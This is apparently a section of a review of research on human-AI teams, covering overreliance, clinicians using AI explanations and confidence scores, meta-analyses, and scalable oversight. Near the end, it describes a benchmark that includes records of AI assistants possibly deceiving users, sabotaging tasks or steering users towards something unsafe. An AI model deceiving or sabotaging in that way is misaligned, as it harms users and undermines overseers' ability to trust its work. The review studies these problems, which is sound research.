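People can also learn an AI's weaknesses by working with it. *Three Maxims for Developing Human-Centered AI for Decision Making* (Bansal, 2021) describes a game in which people saw a series of objects and, for each one, either accepted an AI's recommendation or did the task themselves. Accepting a wrong recommendation lost them points. In one version, the AI was wrong whenever the object was a small circle, which participants had to discover for themselves. One participant first learned to distrust small red circles but kept losing points on small blue ones. After about 45 rounds, they realised that colour did not matter and made the best choice from then on.

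When Marvin erred only on a particular kind of object, the share of people making the best choice rose towards 100%. By definition, always making that choice earns at least as much as always accepting Marvin's recommendations or always working alone, and it earns more than either when Marvin is useful for only some objects. People did worse when the errors took more conditions to describe or when the objects had more features. If Marvin could also make random errors on other objects, the share stayed close to 50%, even after many rounds.

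Real models rarely fail in such simple patterns. The decision tree that Behzad and colleagues trained to predict their AI's errors had 517 nodes and was still only 66% accurate on a balanced set of right and wrong answers. Nobody could learn such a pattern by trial and error, so it makes more sense to show people the relevant figure for each case. What people have learned can also go out of date. In another of Bansal's experiments, an update made the AI more accurate but introduced errors in cases where people had learned to trust it, and the team's performance fell.

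### Answering before seeing the AI

Another way to reduce overreliance is to make people think before they can accept an answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) calls this cognitive forcing. In an experiment with 199 people, some had to make their own decision before seeing the AI's, some had to wait for the AI's suggestion, and some saw it only if they asked. These designs reduced overreliance compared with showing an answer and an explanation. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others.

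The forcing designs also included explanations, so the experiment does not show what forcing would do without them. A fall in overreliance also does not guarantee a more accurate team. In the thousand-case example, accuracy would stay the same if a person kept 20 more of their own right answers when the AI was wrong but also 20 more of their own wrong answers when the AI was right.

In many experiments on confidence, participants answer once before seeing the AI's answer, only so that researchers can measure how much the AI changes their response. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues, Vodrahalli and colleagues, and Li and colleagues all used this procedure. Answering first may itself have made people more careful, so the same displays could work less well in a workplace where the AI's answer is already on the screen. The income experiment of Behzad and colleagues avoids this problem because participants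 saw the AI's answer and its confidence from the start.

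## Studies of clinicians and caseworkers

Experiments with clinicians only partly support the expectation that professionals benefit more from explanations than the volunteers in most experiments do. This expectation follows from Chen and colleagues' argument that people can use an explanation to spot a mistake only if they know something about the task. A dermatologist, for example, knows far more about skin than an online participant knows about strangers' salaries.

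### Probabilities and similar images

Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020), in *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, asked 302 people from 41 countries to sort images of pigmented skin lesions into seven diagnoses. About four in five were dermatologists or training to be. Each batch had 28 images, four for each diagnosis. The participants diagnosed every image alone and then again with one of four aids:

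- an image-recognition network's probability for each of the seven diagnoses
- the network's probability that the lesion was malignant
- similar images with known diagnoses, which the network had retrieved
- the share of 511 earlier human raters who had chosen each diagnosis.

Seeing the network's seven probabilities raised people's accuracy from 63.6% to 77.0%. The malignancy estimate and the similar images did not improve it. People spent 16.5 seconds on the similar images, compared with 4.6 seconds on the seven probabilities, and enlarged fewer of the images as they went on.

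This comparison does not cleanly show that numbers help more than explanations. The screen with similar images showed the closest matches for every diagnosis but gave neither the network's answer nor its confidence, so participants had to draw their own conclusions. The malignancy figure was also a number, and it failed because it did not indicate which of the seven possible diagnoses was correct.

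The network alone was right on 80.3% of a test set in which harmless moles were the largest group. It scored 77.7% when every diagnosis counted equally, as in the batches, so doctors with its probabilities roughly matched it. Tschandl and colleagues also report a combination that beat both people and AI, but they produced it by calculation, so no doctor had to decide when to believe the network. Pooling the answers of groups of raters gave 73.7%, the network scored 76.9% on the same images, and merging the two gave 81.0%.

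Where doctors did have to decide, their confidence was a useful guide to when the probabilities would help. The most experienced raters gained about 13 points from the probabilities when they were unsure of their first diagnosis, but nothing when they were sure. This is roughly consistent with Li and Steyvers' switch-point rule.

Heatmaps were useful in the same study, though not when shown beside a recommendation. The researchers noticed that the network relied unusually heavily on the skin around the lesion when it diagnosed pigmented actinic keratosis, a growth caused by sun damage. Sun-damaged skin surrounds these growths, but doctors who concentrate on the lesion tend to miss this clue. After a lecturer pointed it out to 189 medical students, they recognised 47.3% of these growths, up from 32.5%, and their accuracy across all seven diagnoses rose from 55.2% to 59.1%. The study had no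 comparison group that repeated the test without the lesson, but most of the improvement was on the diagnosis the lesson covered. The students never used the network themselves. They were taught a fact about skin that a few researchers had learned by interpreting the network once.

### Adding reasons to a recommendation

A cleaner test is to give some professionals the AI's recommendation alone and others the same recommendation with an explanation. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, ran this test with 153 primary care doctors, who typed diagnoses for 12 photographs of skin conditions. Everyone saw the AI's prediction and its confidence. Some also saw a heatmap, some saw similar images, and some read an explanation by GPT-4V, a language model that can process images.

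In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 American radiologists 20 published cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group had no AI. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Two further experiments tested heatmaps. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) describes one with 35 neurosurgeons. In the other, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 clinicians to judge the causes of acute respiratory failure.

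| Professionals | Gain from the AI's prediction | Gain from the prediction and an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Neurosurgeons | 5.2 points | 6.0 points (heatmap) |
| Hospital clinicians | 2.9 points | 4.4 points (heatmap) |
| Primary care doctors | 25.8 points | 17.7 points (written) |
| Radiologists | 5.0 points | 12.2 points (step by step) |

The heatmaps added about a point in each case. In the neurosurgeons' experiment, 31% of the changes people made to their decisions in response to the heatmaps were for the worse.

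The written explanations had opposing effects. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) reported that the clinicians in Xu and colleagues' experiment did best without an explanation. This was true of the participants, but each group had fewer than 40 doctors, so the eight-point gap could easily be due to chance. The plausible effect of written explanations ranges from 21 points worse to 4 points better.

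None of these doctors came near the AI's accuracy. Averaged over all the groups, they named the right condition first about a third of the time with its help, while the AI was right in about 79% of cases. Wrong advice hardly lowered the doctors' accuracy, which Xu and colleagues call resilience, but doctors who get 11.5% of cases right alone have few right answers to lose. A comparison with 320 medical students is better evidence that experience protects people from wrong advice, since the students were more likely to be right only when the AI was right.

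Members of the public responded differently in a companion experiment, in which 623 people without medical training judged whether a mole was cancerous with help from an AI that was right 83% of the time. Compared with showing only the prediction and its confidence, adding a written explanation raised people's accuracy by 4.8 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 when the AI was wrong. With effects of that size, explanations would raise average accuracy for any AI that is right more than about 58% of the time. They therefore raised it here, mostly by making people more willing to agree with the AI.

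### Did the radiologists catch more errors?

The radiologists' result is the best evidence among these studies that a model's reasons help professionals. Radiologists did 7.2 points better with step-by-step reasoning than with the diagnosis alone. Spitzer and colleagues attribute the gain to radiologists getting better at telling when the model was wrong.

Their figures on who followed the model's advice suggest that the reasoning helped radiologists reject mistakes far more than the list of five diagnoses did, but no more than giving no explanation. Radiologists who read the reasoning followed a wrong diagnosis 30% of the time. Those who saw only the diagnosis followed it 25% or 31% of the time when it was wrong, depending on whether the few words that came with it were correct. Those who saw the list followed the model's first choice in 63% to 80% of the cases where it was wrong.

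Part of the gain came from better answers, because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step changed its diagnoses as well as its text. It got 16 of the 20 cases right instead of 15. If radiologists accept about nine in ten correct diagnoses, one more correct diagnosis could raise their score by up to 4.5 percentage points, depending on how often they would have solved that case anyway. The advantage of the reasoning remained after the researchers adjusted for whether the advice was correct, but it was no longer significant when they kept only the cases where every version of the advice was right or every version was wrong. On those cases, radiologists scored 94.0% with the reasoning and 89.6% with the diagnosis alone.

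The model alone outscored every group of radiologists, so this experiment does not show complementarity with or without explanations. It also leaves open whether a confidence score would have worked as well as the reasoning, because no group saw one.

### Pointing to something a professional can see

Heatmaps seem to do better when people can settle the question by looking at what is marked. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) tested them with factory workers who inspected electronic products for defects and with radiologists who looked for lesions on chest X-rays. Heatmaps raised accuracy by 7.7 points for the factory workers and 4.7 for the radiologists, compared with showing them only the same AI's predictions. This measure of accuracy gave equal weight to defective and sound items. A worker can look at the highlighted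 patch of a circuit board and see whether there is a fault. Fok and Weld expect this kind of explanation to work.

Bleeding in the brain is a similar case. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) reports on a trial in *The Lancet Digital Health*, which appears to be the same trial that *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024) had described. Fifty radiologists and 75 less expert clinicians and trainees each read 50 head scans three times, in separate sessions: without AI, with the AI's verdict, and with both its verdict and annotations on the scan. The AI was right on 80% of the scans.

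Correct advice with annotations raised the odds of a right diagnosis by 84%. A clinician who would otherwise be right 75% of the time would then be right about 85% of the time. The 84% figure overstates the effect of the annotations because it compares annotated advice with no AI at all and leaves out the scans on which the advice was wrong. However, Gaube and colleagues report that annotations made clinicians less likely to reject correct advice, especially on the harder scans that showed a bleed. Reading times did not fall significantly.

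The trial's main finding, that rejecting good advice did more damage than accepting bad advice, depends partly on the AI's accuracy. The AI gave 40 correct recommendations for every 10 wrong ones, so clinicians had four times as many chances to reject good advice as to accept bad advice. This ratio also favours any aid that simply makes clinicians agree with the AI more often.

Two studies of melanoma diagnosis used explanations modelled on how dermatologists describe lesions. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023) found that explanations raised doctors' trust in the AI and confidence in their diagnoses, but the rise in accuracy was not significant. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024) found that 76 participants were significantly more accurate with explanations than with predictions alone.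 More experienced participants did not benefit more, which counts somewhat against the idea that an explanation works by engaging what the doctor already knows, though perhaps all the participants knew enough to benefit.

### When the model is biased

Jabbour and colleagues also gave their clinicians predictions from deliberately biased models, one of which favoured a diagnosis of pneumonia in any patient aged 80 or over. Working alone, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. Biased predictions lowered their accuracy by 11.3 points without heatmaps and 9.1 points with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Bihorac (2026) writes in *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis first?* that the heatmaps did little to recover the loss.

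This study was close to an ideal test of the argument that people who know the task can reject a bad reason. The biased models' heatmaps highlighted parts of the X-ray unrelated to the diagnosis, such as bones, and any clinician knows that pneumonia does not show there. Yet the clinicians mostly followed the predictions. Many had not known that a model could be biased in this way, so they may have seen an odd heatmap as a display quirk rather than a warning.

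A confidence score might not have done better. If the model gives pneumonia a high probability because the patient is old, its score will be high, and calibration across all patients can hide the problem. The AI's track record on patients over 80, the kind of figure Behzad and colleagues showed their participants, would reveal it, but only if someone thought to split the record by age.

Tschandl and colleagues found that plain probabilities can also mislead people. They altered the network's output for some images so that it favoured a random wrong diagnosis. The 155 raters typically gained 9.5 points in accuracy with the unaltered output but lost 6.3 points with the altered output. Both experts and beginners lost accuracy.

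Doctors may miss a false claim in written advice even when they are able to check it. Bihorac describes a trial in Lahore by Qazi and colleagues, in which 44 physicians took a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its answers, then worked through six written cases. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the AI's suggestions. In one case, the AI suggested the nerve disease ALS and cited an electrical muscle test that was not in the patient's file. The physicians who received flawed advice averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who received only accurate advice. All of the physicians took the course, so the trial did not measure how much worse they would have done without it.

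### Misweighing a probability

Explanations would add little in many of these tasks if professionals used a probability as an ideal statistician would. Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz tested how far radiologists are from that ideal in a working paper, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. They varied whether radiologists saw an AI's predicted probabilities for a chest X-ray and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. The history improved their diagnoses, but the AI's probabilities did not consistently do so.

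The radiologists made two errors, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023). They gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own, and they ignored the overlap between the two. Suppose half of the patients in a group have pneumonia, and the radiologist and the AI each put the chance at 70% after examining one patient's scan. If their evidence is unrelated, the combined odds are (7/3) × (7/3), or about 5.4 to 1, which is a probability of 84%. If both are responding to the same shadow on the lung, the second opinion adds nothing and the probability is still 70%.

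The figure is 70% in both situations. With an annotation marking the shadow, the radiologist could tell which situation applied. This may be the best argument for showing professionals some of the AI's reasons even when its score is well calibrated. Agarwal and colleagues did not test such annotations, because their radiologists saw only probabilities. A score calibrated separately for each level of the radiologist's confidence would also account for the overlap, at least on average.

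Unless radiologists can learn to avoid these errors, the best arrangement the researchers found gives most cases either to the AI or to a radiologist working alone, and few to a radiologist with AI help. This arrangement, known as deferral, uses no explanations.

Averages also hide differences between doctors. Harvard Medical School's *Does AI Help or Hurt Human Radiologists' Performance?* describes later research in which AI help improved some radiologists' performance and worsened others'. *Calibrating Reliance* found an average gain of only two points across more than 300 medical professionals and six kinds of diagnosis. Ignoring good advice was again the more common and more harmful mistake. Several of the six kinds of diagnosis also appear among the seven clinical datasets of Campagner and colleagues.

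Having doctors commit to a diagnosis first does not clearly solve the problem. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, the order made no difference to final accuracy. Bihorac describes a trial with 70 American physicians in which scores averaged 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when the physician did, a difference that could be chance. When the AI had seen the physician's list of three diagnoses, its answer included all three in 48% of the exchanges, whereas the lists overlapped completely in only 3% when the AI went first. A doctor who hears their own list repeated may take it for independent agreement, the same mistake about overlapping evidence that Agarwal and colleagues found.

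### Using a risk score to allocate readings

Breast cancer screening programmes can use an AI's score to decide how many radiologists read a mammogram. Many European programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, one group had this standard reading. In the other, an AI system rated each examination from 1 to 10 for risk of cancer. One radiologist read the examinations rated 1 to 9, and two read those rated 10.

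If a tenth of the examinations receive the top rating, screening 1,000 women takes 1,100 readings instead of 2,000, or 45% fewer. The trial's interim results showed a 44% fall in reading workload. In the full results, which Gommers and colleagues published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard reading, without more false alarms. The remaining cancers, which were found between screenings, were 12% less common in the AI group, but that difference was not statistically significant.

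These figures imply that radiologists using AI found nearly 30% more cancers at screening. If they had found the same number as the other group, a 12% fall in cancers found between screenings would have raised the detection rate to only about 76%. Most of the improvement therefore comes from extra cancers found at screening, and some of them may have been growing too slowly to cause trouble before the next screening.

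The allocation works without an explanation of the risk score if the score discriminates well, so that the second radiologist's time goes to the women most likely to have cancer. However, the radiologists in the AI group also saw the score as they read, and on higher-risk examinations they saw marks on the image where the system detected suspicious areas. The marks are a simple form of explanation because, like the annotations on brain scans, they show the radiologist something to examine.

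The extra detections may have come from the marks drawing attention to small tumours, from high scores making radiologists look longer, or from the second readings being concentrated on the women at highest risk. Separating these explanations would have required another group whose radiologists worked with the score but no marks. The trial also had no group in which the AI alone decided whom to call back for further tests, so it cannot show whether radiologists using the AI outperformed the AI alone.

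Trials of medical products normally test the whole package, because that is what a hospital would buy. Novak and colleagues (2026), for example, studied a tool for head scans that lists the abnormalities it detects and overlays their location on the image. Comparing doctors with and without such a tool can show a hospital whether it helps, but a gain could come from the list, the overlay or both. Small laboratory experiments like those of Xu and colleagues can isolate the effect of an explanation, but the doctors in them have to diagnose from a photograph without seeing the patient.

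### Call workers and a faulty score

The clearest case of professionals recognising bad scores comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. A computer model gives each report a risk score from 1 to 20. For a time, a technical fault caused errors in some of the model's inputs, so workers saw scores that were too high or too low. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen.

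The workers' decisions changed after the county introduced the model, so they were paying attention to it. But they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They had no explanation of the score, but *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* notes in its summary of the research that they had access to the correct information in the county's data systems. The fault affected inputs about a family's earlier contact with child welfare, and a worker could look up that history. The workers had also taken the call, so they knew what the caller had alleged.

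Like the doctor who knows about an unrecorded bleed, the call workers had information that did not depend on the model, and the score conflicted with it. They may never have known that anything was broken. If a family with a long history of serious reports got a low score, the workers only had to trust the history.

The evidence has limits that a laboratory experiment would not. De-Arteaga and colleagues judged a score wrong if it differed from what the model would have produced with correct inputs. This identifies malfunctions but not whether a child was in danger, so the study does not show whether the workers' overrides were right or whether the workers and the model together did better than either alone. The study also did not randomly assign workers to see an explanation. A list of the inputs beside each score might have exposed the fault on the first day, since a worker would have seen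 a family with several earlier reports listed as having none.

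## What pooled analyses of many experiments show

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments into one average. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) used one in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* to test for complementarity and to check whether explanations or confidence scores made it more likely.

They searched three databases for peer-reviewed papers in English published between January 2020 and June 2023. A paper qualified only if it described an original experiment and reported how well people alone, the AI alone and the two together performed. It also had to give the number of participants and the spread of their scores, or enough information to work these out. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified. These papers covered 106 experiments and yielded 370 results, because many experiments had several groups or measures.

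### A common scale

The experiments measured success in different ways, from the share of correct answers to the quality of written summaries. To compare them, Vaccaro and colleagues converted each result to Hedges' g:

g = J × (team's average − comparison average) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how far individual scores typically lie from the average, and J is a number slightly below 1 that corrects for small samples. Suppose people average 80% alone and 84% with an AI, and the standard deviation is 10 percentage points. Then g is about 0.4. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. To test for complementarity, researchers compare the team with whichever party did better alone. If the AI in this example scored 86% alone, g would be about −0.2, so the team would have improved on the person without being complementary.

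One drawback is that the standard deviation depends on how many questions each person answers. The score of someone who is usually right 80% of the time varies by about 10 points through luck alone over 15 questions, but by only about 2 points over 500. Vaccaro and colleagues' data include experiments of both lengths, so the same four-point gain can count as a modest effect in one and a large one in another.

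### Teams against the better of the two

On average, teams did worse than the better of the person and the AI working alone, with a g of −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). They did better than people alone, with a g of 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74). If scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, teams would score about 2 points below the better of the two and 6 points above people alone. The estimated gain over people alone may be too high, because less precise experiments tended to report larger gains, which suggests that some disappointing results went unpublished. Vaccaro and colleagues found no such pattern when they compared teams with the better of the two.

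However, in decision tasks scored by accuracy, the human-AI team outscored both the human alone and the AI alone in 140 of 315 results (44%), though some of those leads will be due to chance. The results varied far more than chance alone would produce.

The kind of task accounted for some of the variation. In decision tasks, where people chose among options or gave a number, g was −0.27 (−0.44 to −0.10). In creation tasks, such as writing text or making images, it was 0.19 (−0.09 to 0.48). The difference was statistically significant, but the gain in creation tasks was not, because it was based on only 34 results.

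Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creation tasks combine parts that need human insight with routine parts that an AI can do well. A person can also read and edit a draft without knowing how the model produced it, which may make the model's reasons less important. Vaccaro and colleagues note that the few generative AI studies that measured performance tended to leave out how well the AI did alone, which made complementarity hard to assess.

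### Explanations and confidence scores

The supplement to the 2024 analysis gives separate averages for experiments with and without each aid. Each average compares the team with the human or the AI alone, whichever did better.

| What people saw | Results | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | 142 | −0.25 | −0.43 to −0.06 |
| No explanation | 228 | −0.21 | −0.41 to −0.01 |
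| Confidence score | 101 | −0.12 | −0.31 to 0.07 |
| No confidence score | 269 | −0.29 | −0.50 to −0.08 |

Neither explanations nor confidence scores made a statistically significant difference. Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that researchers may wish to give them less attention and instead study the type of task and the division of work.

These figures leave open whether the aids are useful. If the groups in each comparison were independent, the plausible effect of an explanation would range from about −0.31 to 0.23 standard deviations, and that of a confidence score from about −0.11 to 0.45. If accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 points, a confidence score could therefore lower it by about one point or raise it by more than four. The figures also leave open whether explanations or scores work better, because the analysis never compares the two. Some participants saw both, and their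 results count towards both averages.

### What a comparison between experiments can hide

A single experiment usually assigns participants at random to see an explanation or not, so the groups should otherwise be alike. To test the effect of explanations, Vaccaro and colleagues used a moderator analysis that mostly compares separate experiments, which also differ in their tasks, participants and AI systems.

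Such a comparison could hide a real benefit. In their data, g averaged −0.54 when the AI was stronger than the person and 0.46 when the person was stronger. Suppose explanations always raised g by 0.2, but the AI was stronger in 80% of the results with explanations and 60% of those without. Both groups would then average −0.14, and explanations would appear to have no effect.

Results also varied widely with the type of AI and the type of data. Teams averaged −0.59 with simple models and −0.02 with deep neural networks. They averaged −1.08 on numerical data and 0.07 on images. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that such factors interact, so explanations might help with one type of AI and not another, but they had too few studies to test this.

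The analysis also records only whether people saw an explanation, not what kind. A path drawn through a maze, which people can check at a glance, counts the same as a chart of the factors behind a prediction. Confidence scores are also grouped together, whether or not they separate right answers from wrong ones. Guo and colleagues recommend first testing people without explanations to find out what information they lack, then choosing explanations that supply it.

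### Who was stronger at the start

The AI was stronger than the people in 249 of the 370 results. The average was −0.54 (−0.71 to −0.37) for those results and 0.46 (0.28 to 0.66) for results where the people were stronger. This difference is about six times the difference between results with and without confidence scores. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI.

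That may be true, but the same pattern could arise from arithmetic alone. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision, and people often keep their own answers. In the thousand-case example, the AI is right in 150 disagreements and the person in 100. Suppose the person accepts the AI's answer in half of the disagreements where it is right and 30% of those where it is wrong. They will settle 75 + 70 = 145 disagreements correctly, and the team will score 84.5%, just below the AI's 85%. If instead the person scores 85% and the AI 80%, a person who accepts advice at the same rates will settle 50 + 105 = 155 correctly. The team will then score 85.5% and beat both the person and the AI, although the person is no better at telling good advice from bad.

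An explanation could therefore seem to succeed with a weaker AI and fail with a stronger one, even if it had the same effect on how people responded to right and wrong advice from both. Two-thirds of the results come from the less favourable situation, where the AI is stronger. A low average for teams with explanations may reflect how researchers paired people with AI systems as much as the effect of the explanations.

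A reviewer quoted in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information* argued that researchers tend to choose tasks on which AI does well, and that average accuracy doesn't adequately measure whether people catch rare but serious errors, an important reason for keeping them involved. In an experiment with 30 questions, only about 3% of participants would see an error that occurs once in 1,000 cases, so an explanation that helped people catch such errors would barely change the average. Vaccaro and colleagues accept the point about rare errors and suggest measures that weight errors by how serious they are.

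### Comparisons within experiments

Two other meta-analyses compare people who saw only an AI's advice with people in the same experiment who also saw an explanation. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) pooled nine articles, and *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 27. Both included only classification experiments that assigned different people to each kind of help.

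| Comparison | Schemmer and colleagues | Haag |
|---|---|---|
| AI with explanation against no AI | 0.59 (0.39 to 0.79) | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) |
| AI with explanation against AI advice alone | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) |

The two analyses agree closely that most of the gain over unaided people comes from the AI's advice and that explanations add little. Only Haag's estimate of what explanations add is statistically significant, because it draws on 7,706 participants, compared with 999 for Schemmer and colleagues' estimate. If accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 points, Haag's estimate would mean that explanations add about one point. Neither estimate measures complementarity, which would require a comparison with the AI working alone.

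Even this small gain is uncertain. Haag rated each study's risk of bias from flaws such as unclear random assignment or selective reporting. The estimated effect of explanations was g = 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias but only 0.05, which was not statistically significant, in those with a low risk. Without the high-risk studies, the overall estimate falls to 0.07 (−0.01 to 0.15).

Effects can be larger in particular settings even when the average is small. Schemmer and colleagues estimate that the true effect in a new experiment could plausibly be anywhere from −0.59 to 0.74. Their analysis includes an article by Alufaisan and colleagues in which some people saw rules explaining the AI's predictions. Those people scored 60.0% when predicting whether defendants would reoffend, compared with 63.9% for people who saw only the predictions. They scored 73.0% when predicting incomes, compared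 with 70.0%, though that gain could be due to chance.

Haag tested whether the kind of explanation accounted for such differences and found no significant effect, but compared only three kinds: the importance of each input, similar examples, and changes to the input that would alter the prediction. People can rarely use any of these to verify an answer, so the result is little evidence for or against Fok and Weld's claim that explanations are useful only when they help people do so.

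Schemmer and colleagues counted confidence scores as explanations, so their average is a poor guide to whether confidence scores or other explanations are better. Only two of their 11 comparisons with plain advice involved confidence scores, with effects of −0.03 and 0.02. Leaving out those two and keeping the other weights the same would raise the average from 0.07 to about 0.09.

The larger of those two comparisons, from an experiment by Fügener and colleagues on identifying dog breeds, is more relevant to whether interpretability is necessary. People scored 79.9% when shown only the AI's answer and 80.1% when also shown a confidence score. Each group outperformed both unaided people and the AI alone, so both achieved complementarity without an explanation, and one did so without a confidence score.

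### Explanations with feedback

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue that most of the 74 studies in Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis gave people little chance to learn how to use the AI. A typical study had one session, 30 questions and no practice. Only ten studies included groups that found out the right answer after each question.

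Berger and colleagues split the results with explanations by whether people received this feedback. With feedback, g was 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48), and without it, −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11), an estimated difference of 0.60 (0 to 0.94). When people saw no explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can learn from feedback how reliable the AI is. If so, Vaccaro and colleagues' average for explanations combines a possible benefit in a few experiments with a loss in most of the others, and their advice to study explanations less may be premature.

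The evidence for this is thin, because only 24 results combine explanations with feedback. Bansal and colleagues' experiment, one of the 74 studies, gave feedback and tested 11 combinations of task and explanation, so it may account for nearly half of those results. Its AI was about as accurate as people, and showing explanations along with a confidence score had no measurable benefit over showing the score alone. The positive average may therefore be due more to the choice of AI and the confidence score than to the explanations.

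Berger and colleagues found the same direction of effect for feedback when they adjusted for Vaccaro and colleagues' other factors one at a time. But none of the studies varied feedback experimentally, and Berger and colleagues say only experiments that do could establish its effect.

### Arrangements other than advice

In almost all of these experiments, people chose whether to accept an AI's advice. Only three of the 106 experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled divided the work between people and the AI in advance. The average effect in those three was g = 0.22 (−0.42 to 0.87), which is too uncertain to show a gain. In one of them, by Hemmer and colleagues, a model classified the images on which it was predicted to do better than a person, and people classified the rest. The team scored 84%, compared with 67% for people alone and 75% for the AI alone, and people did not need the model's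 reasons.

In another, by Lee and colleagues, physical therapists reviewed an AI's analysis of each patient and gave the AI feedback on particular features, which it used to revise its assessment. Together they scored 93%, compared with 75% for the therapists alone and 87% for the AI alone. This arrangement does seem to need some interpretability, since the therapists could correct a feature only if they could see and understand it. In the third experiment, people edited AI-written summaries, and the results were worse than the summaries people wrote alone.

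Another option is to collect the person's and the AI's judgments independently and combine them by a fixed procedure. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compares one such procedure with AI advice that came with explanations, using existing data from 1,423 people in 16 experimental groups. The procedure was more accurate in 11 of the 16 comparisons. Among expert dermatologists, explanations did not improve on plain advice, but the procedure raised accuracy by three points. It did worse than explained advice only in detecting fake hotel reviews, where people alone did little better than chance and so could add almost nothing.

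## Tests on tasks where the AI is stronger than the person

A more accurate AI leaves fewer errors for people to catch. Suppose an AI answers 950 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions correctly, and a person answers 800 correctly, including half of the 50 that the AI gets wrong. They disagree on 200 questions, and the AI is right on 175 of them. If the person overrode the AI in randomly chosen disagreements, they would be right one time in eight, compared with two times in five in the earlier thousand-case example. For overrides based on a warning sign, such as a low score or a weak argument, to improve accuracy, the sign must be more than seven times as common in disagreements where the AI is wrong as in those where it is right. In the earlier example, it had to be more than one and a half times as common.

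Checking also pays less when the AI is more accurate. In the earlier example, where a person earns 50 cents for each right answer, checking was worth 10 cents per question when the AI was right 80% of the time. If the AI were right 95% of the time, the same effort would be worth only 2.5 cents per question.

AI safety researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for supervising AI systems that outperform their supervisors. *Confirmation bias* (2025) tested ways to help people judge the output of GPT-4, including research guidance that the model wrote. The paper concludes that it is hard to give meaningful help to people judging an AI that is usually but not always right.

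### A broad test with GPT-5-mini

Xu and colleagues (not the team that tested primary care doctors) assembled 1,886 items from nine sources. The items included graduate-level science questions, obscure facts, questions about long documents, and records of AI assistants that may have been deceiving their users or sabotaging a task. GPT-5-mini answered each item 20 times, and the researchers used its most common answer and its average stated confidence in that answer. More than 420 laypeople also answered the items. They could search the internet and consult AI tools, but not rely on AI alone.

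The researchers left one source out of the deferral test because the model got 98.3% of its items right. They used 40% of the remaining items to set the deferral rules and tested them on the other 952. The model scored 68.9%, and people, by majority vote, scored 49.9%. The best rules scored 69.3%, which is 0.4 points, or about four items, better than the model alone. The study had only about a 5% chance of detecting an effect that small.

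Even a perfect rule for choosing between the person's answer and the model's would have reached only 77.8% accuracy, because people were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of items. These figures imply that people correctly answered about 60% of the items the model got right, but only 29% of those it got wrong.

The confidence score helped identify the model's errors. On the 191 items where the model was least confident relative to other items from the same source, the score's AUROC was about 0.80, higher than that of the two-level score in the thousand-case example. But a low score did not mean that a person was likely to be right, and people did no better than the model on these items. In the test portion of 122 items, the model was right on 46 and people on 43. Only the people were right on 19 and only the model on 22, so a rule for choosing between their answers would have needed some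 way to tell those two groups of items apart.

On the 306 deception items, the score was no better than chance at separating the model's right answers from its wrong ones (AUROC of about 0.50). People still had something to contribute on these items, because they tended to notice social manipulation while the model noticed technical threats. On one set of conversations, in which an assistant might be steering a user towards something unsafe, people scored 83.3% and the model 81.7%.

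### Two candidate answers with explanations

Xu and colleagues also tested whether the model could help people with the low-confidence items. In what they call top-2 assistance, 46 new participants saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a brief explanation. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% without help to 38.3%. The model alone scored 37.7%, a difference of two answers out of 366. The accuracy of the majority vote rose less, from 35.2% to 38.5%.

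Most of the improvement came from people adopting correct suggestions. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points on items the model had answered correctly and by 5.3 points on the others. The smaller gain could be due to chance. Participants leaned towards the first suggestion even when the second was right. Suggestions helped when they gave people something specific to look for in a long text. On tedious items, people sometimes took a wrong suggestion as a shortcut.

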